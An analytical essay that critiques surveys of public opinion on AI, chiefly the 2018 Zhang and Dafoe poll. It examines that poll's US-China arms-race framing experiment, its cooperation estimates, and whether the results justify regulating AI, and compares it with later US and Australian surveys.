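In the second experiment, all 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the US and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. What came next depended on which of four groups a person was in, according to the questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*:

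- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- The war-risks group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. The text ended with Elon Musk calling national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
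- The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization", but also thought that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then responded to two statements, shown in random order. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

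| Group | People | More military AI: agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Cooperate: agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War risks | 493 | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

Most of the remaining respondents were neutral, and 12% to 16% did not know.

The examples in the statements may have made both proposals easier to accept. The military statement mentioned research funding for universities as well as the armed forces, so someone could agree with it mainly because they support university research. The cooperation statement mentioned common safety standards.

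### A fall of 27%, or of three points

Zhang and Dafoe report one effect, writing that the war-risks text reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". The share of people who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, a change that chance could easily produce. Readers might well take "27%" to mean that the share fell to about 36%.

The published answers show where the 27% must come from:

1. Score each answer from 2 ("strongly agree") to −2 ("strongly disagree"). Among people with an opinion, the average is 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the war-risks group.
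2. Give everyone who answered "don't know" the average for all four groups, about 0.55, as the survey's rule requires. The two averages become 0.61 and 0.45.
3. Divide the difference by the control group's score. Before rounding, this is 0.168 / 0.613, or 27%.

So the figure is a relative fall in an average score, and its size depends on where zero falls on the scale. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen 5%, from 3.61 to 3.45. The report's executive summary describes the effect much better, as a slight decrease.

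The change came mostly at the ends of the scale. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. This difference between the two groups may still be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published answers puts the *p*-value at about 0.02, or perhaps 0.04 after allowing for the weights. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. With that many, the stricter threshold that Zhang and Dafoe used for the ten products and the 13 governance challenges would require a *p*-value below 0.008, which the war-risks effect does not meet.

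### Why the other messages may have failed

The common-humanity group's answers count against the idea that information about the dangers lowered support for military AI. That group read the same paragraph about runaway weapons and nuclear escalation as the war-risks group, but its support for military investment was about the same as the control group's (averaging 0.60 against 0.61). If the effect is real, it came from Musk's sentence rather than the description of the risks. This is possible, since Musk blamed competition between nations, while Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended on a hopeful note. Combining the two groups that read the warning shrinks the effect to about 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

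Another problem is that about 38% of every group, including the control group, had already read the warning before the experiment began. Earlier in the survey, each respondent saw five of 13 governance challenges. The 13 included the US–China arms race, whose description contained the passage about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation almost word for word. This would make any effect of the paragraph look smaller. Anyone with the public data could repeat the analysis without those people.

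The nationalism message had a similar handicap. Every respondent had just read that China was investing billions, and the military statement itself mentioned the danger of falling behind. There was little left for the message to add. (If anything, it went the wrong way. Average support for military investment was 0.08 lower than in the control group, though a difference that small means nothing with about 500 people in each group.)

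A poll from the same summer suggests that mentioning a rival does affect support for military AI when people haven't already been prompted to think of one. In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 internet users whether "AI technologies should be developed for warfare", and then whether they should be if "adversaries already are developing them".

| Answer | No mention of adversaries (%) | If adversaries are developing them (%) |
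|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 45 |
| No | 39 | 25 |
| Don't know | 32 | 30 |

Opponents of developing military AI led by nine points when the question did not mention adversaries, and supporters led by 20 points when it did. When adversaries were mentioned, 51% of men and 39% of women favoured development. In the Oxford survey, every group that considered military AI did so with a rival mentioned, so the survey's 49% is best compared with the 45% in the second column.

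The Brookings result probably overstates the effect, because the second question came straight after the first and gave people an obvious reason to reconsider. Asking two separate groups, as Zhang and Dafoe did, would have avoided this. But the pattern was still present in a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In that survey, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, a 14-point increase, compared with 15 points in 2018.

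### Whether people saw a trade-off

Across the whole Oxford sample, the correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05. If people had seen military investment and cooperation as alternatives, those who favoured one would have tended to reject the other, making the correlation strongly negative. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many respondents did not think the two policies were mutually exclusive.

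This is a reasonable reading, and wanting both can be consistent. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them. But a correlation near zero can also hide a trade-off. People who tend to agree with any statement would have agreed with both, which would push the correlation up and could cancel out the answers of people who did see a conflict. Replacing "don't know" with an average also pulls the correlation towards zero.

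Zhang and Dafoe write that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment, which doesn't fit the correlation between the two answers. About 48% of all respondents favoured more investment, so if the answers were nearly unrelated, the share among supporters of cooperation should have been about the same. A share of 29% would point to a fairly strong trade-off. Either the 29% describes some other group or one of the two numbers is wrong. The correlation seems safer to use because *Appendix C* also gives it for each group separately.

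Those separate correlations were −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 in the nationalism group, −0.12 in the war-risks group and −0.01 in the common-humanity group. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. But with about 500 people in each group, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the four differ no more than one would expect by chance.

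*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* recommends testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, explaining that military investment in AI makes cooperation with China less likely. Such tests would show whether people can be persuaded that there is a trade-off, but not which policy they prefer. A survey has to make people choose between military investment and cooperation to measure that preference.

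Some recent polls have done so, though they asked about regulation or slowing down rather than military spending. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk of losing the lead to China, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Slowing down seems harder to accept. In a Politico poll from September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind to reduce that danger (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead. Pew found a similar divide in June, when 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in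 AI.

### Where cooperation seemed possible

Zhang and Dafoe also asked each respondent how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on three issues, drawn at random from five of the governance challenges. The averages in the table exclude respondents who said they did not know.

| Issue | Average chance (%) | Chance above 60% (% of people) | Chance below 40% (% of people) |
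|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe and aligned with human values | 48 | 28 | 32 |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 45 | 25 | 37 |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 43 | 23 | 37 |
| Guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation | 40 | 19 | 44 |
| Preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 39 | 18 | 45 |

(Zhang and Dafoe give 40% for surveillance, presumably because of their rule for "don't know" answers.)

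The researchers describe these results as showing that Americans see some potential for cooperation, which is true, but pessimists outnumbered optimists on every issue. The middle band of the scale was again the most common answer for all five issues, so the 48% for safe and aligned AI could come largely from people with no firm view. The lower figures for the last two issues reflect real doubt.

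Zhang and Dafoe find the low score for surveillance unsurprising, given how differently the two governments treat human rights. But the guarantee for displaced workers scored almost the same, and human rights can hardly explain that. Some respondents may have wondered why the US and China would need to cooperate on unemployment benefits. Safe and trustworthy AI may have scored highest because two governments can easily sign a statement in favour of it, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would require both to give something up.

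There were some grounds for hope in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe mention that China had signalled a willingness to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Chinese company Baidu had just joined the Partnership on AI. By November 2026 the US and Chinese governments were moving ahead with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency communication channel. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* discusses both. The dialogue and the channel are closer to the issue respondents thought most promising than to a ban on weapons or limits on surveillance.

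## Whether the results support an argument for regulating AI

Respondents to the Oxford survey were divided on military investment and on cooperation with China. Press reports portrayed them as far more decided about domestic regulation. When they published the survey, Zhang and Dafoe warned that their results were "more suggestive than conclusive" and raised more questions than they answered, but this warning was not widely repeated. The page introducing their findings lists coverage in Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review.

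### From "managed" to "regulated"

Hao (2019), in the MIT Technology Review article *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, wrote that Americans "overwhelmingly agree" that AI should be regulated. Respondents had agreed that AI requires careful management, which need not involve any law. The article's subheading also said the public thought AI likely to do more harm than good. That result concerned only machines that outperform people, and even for those, 34% expected harm and 27% expected a benefit.

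It is understandable that Hao, a reporter, treated "manage" and "regulate" as the same thing, since Zhang and Dafoe did so too. They describe their own survey as covering trust in organisations to "develop and regulate" AI, although the question said "manage". In their 2020 paper, they also cite other research suggesting that Americans feel AI should be regulated, and call it similar to their findings.

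Kelsey Piper, who covered the survey for Vox, discussed it on American public radio in Marketplace's *Will AI help humanity?* (2019). She described "a lot of skepticism" about whether existing AI systems were helping. The survey hardly shows this, since supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one. Her examples, such as an Amazon hiring tool that took gender into account, came from the news. She then discussed experts' worries that safety research might fall behind, and a listener would have struggled to tell the public's opinions from the experts'.

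AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* includes the survey in a list of polls on worries about AI and support for regulation. It accurately cites the survey only for concern about privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks. But respondents put critical AI systems failure last, so the survey gives little support to the claim that the public wants regulation to prevent catastrophes. A 2017 Morning Consult poll in the same list is more direct evidence of support for regulation, since 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI.

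These uses point towards an argument with four steps:

1. Americans hold real opinions about AI.
2. They want it carefully managed.
3. They lack confidence in the organisations now in charge of it.
4. So the government should regulate it.

Hao's headline contains the middle two steps, and a reader can easily supply the rest. Dafoe drew a more modest conclusion when Hao interviewed him. He said there was no consensus in favour of developing advanced AI, and that people might come to see its development as illegitimate or turn against it. That gives developers a reason to seek public agreement, which they could do with or without regulation.

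### Whether the opinions are real

The classic doubt about polls like these comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In the 1960s he compared the same Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that many had switched sides. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that everyone else was in effect answering at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

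People seem likely to have non-attitudes about AI. Zhang's 2021 review describes how little people know even about AI that affects them directly. Nearly three quarters of American Facebook users did not know that the company sorted them into "interest categories" to choose their adverts and news. Workers' forecasts of whether machines would take their jobs had a correlation as low as 0.11 with economists' forecasts. Zhang also reports that 62% of Americans accepted personalised online services while objecting to the collection of the data behind them. This last result may reflect a hard choice more than confusion, since many people would like the service without the data collection. In the Oxford survey, about a quarter of people did not know whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate.

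The published answers limit how many people can have answered purely at random, if random answers were spread evenly over the available options. When asked about developing AI, only 9% chose "strongly oppose", one of five answers apart from "don't know", so at most 45% of the sample (5 × 9) could have been choosing at random. On careful management, half of any random answers would have been disagreement, and only 6% disagreed, so the limit is 12%. More people than that may have had no opinion on careful management, because people without an opinion often agree with a statement instead of picking at random.

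Agreement hardly changed when the statement was about AI, robots or both, but this is a weak defense of the results because the same would happen if respondents ignored the noun. Steady averages from year to year are also weak evidence, because random answers would also produce them.

Converse's test requires asking the same people again. Dreksler and colleagues did this for their 2023 survey, re-contacting 775 people who had taken part in 2018, and planned to examine whether their views had changed. But Converse needed three rounds to separate random switching from real changes of mind. Two rounds can't do this, and people had plenty of reason to change their minds after ChatGPT's release.

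Differences between respondents are better evidence that their answers are not random. The sociologist Jason Jones modelled a daily survey on the Oxford question about support. His software, described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024), recruits 11 Americans a day from Prolific, an online panel, and asks how far they agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026 it had collected answers from 8,551 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, support rose by 0.2 points for each extra point, out of ten, that people gave their own willingness to take risks. The most and least cautious people therefore differed by two points, which random answers could not produce. Respondents may know little about AI but still have a settled attitude to risk, which they apply to AI when asked.

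Such attitudes can still change. Average support in Jones's survey fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days, in spring 2024, to 0.46 in the last 30. It seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then dropped by roughly a point a year. From December 2024, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, the reverse of the Oxford result. Jones suggests that support may depend on whether a person's own party holds power in Washington. That doesn't fit 2018, when Democrats were more supportive of AI even though Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. However, few politicians were talking about AI then.

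Americans seem to have general leanings for or against AI that surveys can detect. There is much less reason to think that they had firm views in 2018 on specifics such as the Partnership on AI.

### The same questions in Australia

Later surveys reused the questions, which gives another way to judge them. Zhang and colleagues put versions of them to machine-learning researchers in 2019, and the 2023 survey of 13,350 people in the United States and Europe included the careful-management statement again. The fullest reuse was in Australia. *AI for social good?* (Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues, 2020) describes a 73-question survey of 2,019 adults from an online panel, conducted from 1 to 24 April 2020. The sections on support for AI, the problems it raises, confidence in organisations and expectations for the future all included items adapted from the Oxford survey.

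| | United States, 2018 (%) | Australia, 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support developing AI | 41 | 63 |
| Oppose developing AI | 22 | 12 |
| Support developing high-level machine intelligence | 31 | nearly 50 |
| Expect it to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction | 12 | just over 5* |

*Monash University describes this answer only as human extinction.

The Australian figures come from Monash University's *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society*, which presents Australians as more favourable to AI than Americans. The 22-point gap in support is far too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect the different panels, changes in the questions, or the timing, since the Australian survey took place during the country's first pandemic lockdown. Facebook again ranked near the bottom for confidence. Amazon did too among Australians, although Americans had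 rated it much like Apple and Google.

In Australia, 87.3% also supported a new body to govern AI and promote responsible innovation. Yet only a quarter said they knew "a fair bit" or "a lot" about AI, and *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence* (2022), based on the same data, reports that a majority thought they knew little. People evidently find it easy to be enthusiastic about both AI and a regulator, so it is risky to read a demand for regulation as hostility to AI. A body that promotes responsible innovation is also hard to oppose, as is careful management.

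### Agreement in general, disagreement on rules

Zhang herself made the best case against reading the survey as a mandate for any particular regulation. In *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* (December 2019), she began with the finding that 84% of respondents asked about AI alone agreed that it should be carefully managed. She then looked at three uses of AI and argued that the public did not agree on what the rules should be.

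The most telling example is police use of facial recognition. In a Pew survey that Zhang cites, 56% of Americans trusted law enforcement to use it, even though respondents to the Oxford survey put AI surveillance at or near the top of the governance challenges. Trust was lower among people under 30, Black Americans and Democrats, groups that also trust the police less in general. Acceptance also depended on who used the technology. Pew found that 59% thought it acceptable for police to use it to assess security threats in public places, while 15% thought the same of advertisers using it to track how people respond to adverts.

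San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned police use of facial recognition. In a poll sponsored by the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for a moratorium on government use, 79% of Massachusetts voters favoured one. Bills in Congress had not passed. Zhang expected this pattern to continue, with rules where opposition was widespread and little federal regulation.

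The parties wanted different things from social media companies. In 2019, Democrats in Congress were mainly worried about online manipulation and privacy, and Republicans about bias against conservatives. Voters were divided in much the same way. Among Republicans, 54% thought it very likely that platforms censored political viewpoints, compared with 20% of Democrats. Zhang also cites a 2017 poll that found an even split on whether to regulate algorithms that recommend content according to people's politics. A Democrat who wants platforms to remove more false stories and a Republican who wants them to remove fewer posts could both ask for careful management while opposing each other's bills.

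Zhang's third case was autonomous weapons, which only a slim majority of Americans opposed in 2019. She thought machine-learning researchers, who build the key components, might do more than the public could to bring about a ban. That view fits poorly with the expectation she and Dafoe had stated in January, that public opinion would increasingly shape AI policy. Zhang also wrote that explaining the risks of an arms race can reduce support for military AI, but if she meant the Oxford experiment, the evidence is weak.

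The general agreement still has some value. People who disagree about a rule may accept a compromise, and later polls have found majorities in both parties for some specific measures, including mandatory safety standards. But the agreement in 2018 was on a goal, so a legislator could not use it to decide which bill to support.

### Distrust and the demand for regulation

It is hard to argue from distrust of tech companies to government regulation of AI, because respondents had even less confidence in the federal government to manage AI, by about 15 points. If low confidence is a reason not to leave AI to companies, it is also a reason not to give the government control.

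Research on distrust suggests that people don't always reason like this. Zhang and Dafoe discuss a 2010 study by the economist Philippe Aghion and three colleagues, which found that people with little trust in others were more likely to want government regulation, even where they saw the government as corrupt. The explanation is that people who expect businesses to cheat or pollute may prefer a dishonest inspector to none. Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba qualified this finding in 2015, using more extensive data to show that people preferred government regulation if they trusted the government more than they trusted major companies.

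The two studies lead to different predictions for AI. If general distrust creates demand for regulation, Americans should have wanted plenty of it, but if demand depends on which side people trust more, the Oxford figures suggest that they should have wanted rather little. Polls from those years fit the first prediction better. Besides the 71% who wanted national regulations, 51% in a Pew survey thought that tech companies should be regulated more than they were. Zhang reported both the Pew figure and the greater trust in tech companies in her Brookings article, but did not try to reconcile them.

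These findings may not conflict. Pitlik and Kouba's finding is about individuals, and a national average can't show how many people trusted the government more than companies, or whether those people were the ones who wanted regulation. The Oxford survey can't show this either, because Zhang and Dafoe did not ask whether the government should regulate AI. In their closest question, they asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage each problem carefully, so the answers don't distinguish between the two. Aghion's study measured distrust of other people, not distrust of institutions such as Google or Congress.

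The survey asked whether organisations would act in the public's best interests, not which of them had the right to make rules. Someone with no confidence in Congress could therefore consistently hold that only an elected government may impose binding rules on AI, and hope for a better Congress. Many people similarly have a low opinion of the tax authorities without thinking that companies should set their own taxes. But the argument for leaving binding rules to an elected government is about democracy, and the confidence figures are not evidence for it.

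### Independent and scientific bodies

The confidence figures could instead support having someone other than politicians or companies regulate AI. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and those with an opinion trusted scientific organisations as much as tech companies to manage it. An expert regulator with its own scientists, independent of the White House and Congress, might benefit from that trust.

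A RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 came closer to testing the idea. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report that 78% rated the importance of having "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at least six out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

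Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but a person who distrusted everyone on the list would have given the same answer. They also estimated that for each extra point out of ten people gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23% (e^0.208 = 1.23). The odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%, and those of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. People who cared more about oversight therefore leaned towards their own government and, more strongly, towards an international partnership. However, the question was about operating AI systems, which a regulator would not normally do.

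In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) review many surveys and similarly find broad support for regulation among Americans and Britons, but little trust in companies or governments to carry it out effectively on their own.

Independent bodies have problems too. A scientific society can't fine a company or ban a product unless a legislature gives it the power, so its authority would still come from the government that people distrust. The Partnership on AI includes companies it would have to oversee. Organizations outside government can also face political disputes. Google dissolved its AI ethics board in 2019 after employees and outside groups protested against two of its members, including the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The public may also stop trusting a little-known institution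 after its first unpopular decision.

### Who chose the questions

Both surveys came from institutions with something at stake. Northeastern University wanted to show that AI would make higher education more important, and the Center for the Governance of AI was concerned with advanced AI and its risks. Each sponsor's interests are easy to see in the choice of subjects. Gallup, which conducted the Northeastern survey, asked at length about retraining and only briefly about regulation. The Center asked about machines that outperform people, an arms race with China and an accident that kills a tenth of humanity, which few general polls in 2018 would have included.

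Some results did not suit the sponsors. Workers preferred to retrain with an employer rather than at a university, and respondents to the Oxford survey rated harm from AI among the least likely global risks. Both teams published these findings, which is good evidence that they did not write questions just to get the answers they wanted.

The influence was probably stronger on which questions were left out. The 13 "governance challenges" were all presented as problems to manage, and respondents did not have to consider whether managing them might be expensive, cause delays or prevent inventions. They also could not answer that an existing law already dealt with a problem. A survey by a software trade association would presumably have asked about these things and found the public more reluctant to regulate AI.

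A sponsor's views can also affect how results are interpreted. Zhang and Dafoe treated the 82% support for careful management as public opinion that policymakers should know about, but they treated the low rating of AI as a global risk as a sign that the public needed educating. Either interpretation may be right, but people who know too little to judge the danger of AI may also know too little for their support for careful management to carry much weight.

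### A say for people who know little

Some people, including Zhang, would consult the public on principle, regardless of how much it knows. Their argument doesn't depend on Converse being wrong. People who will lose jobs to a technology or have their faces scanned by it have a stake in the decision, just as voters who can't explain monetary policy have a stake in inflation.

One of her examples shows that people can judge a system by its effects without understanding how it works. In 2020, hundreds of British students protested outside the Department for Education against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades and was unfair to students from poorer backgrounds. Officials threw out the grades.

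Zhang also mentions anti-vaccine groups that pushed American states to let parents refuse vaccines for non-medical reasons. In that case, public influence put children's health at risk. A defender of public involvement can answer that the public can have a say without making the final decision, and that people can learn about an issue before they form a view. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to inform respondents in this way. In its 2025 questionnaire, the program told them that some experts feared AI programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, and that others thought such fears exaggerated, before turning to problems with programs already in use.

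If the public deserves a say, though, it deserves one even when it opposes regulation. That principle supports hearings, elections and better surveys, but it doesn't establish that AI should be regulated. Polls also give people only a very limited say, since somebody else picks the subjects and the possible answers. In a British survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, a large majority felt unable to influence how AI develops, and many thought tech companies and governments had too much power over it.
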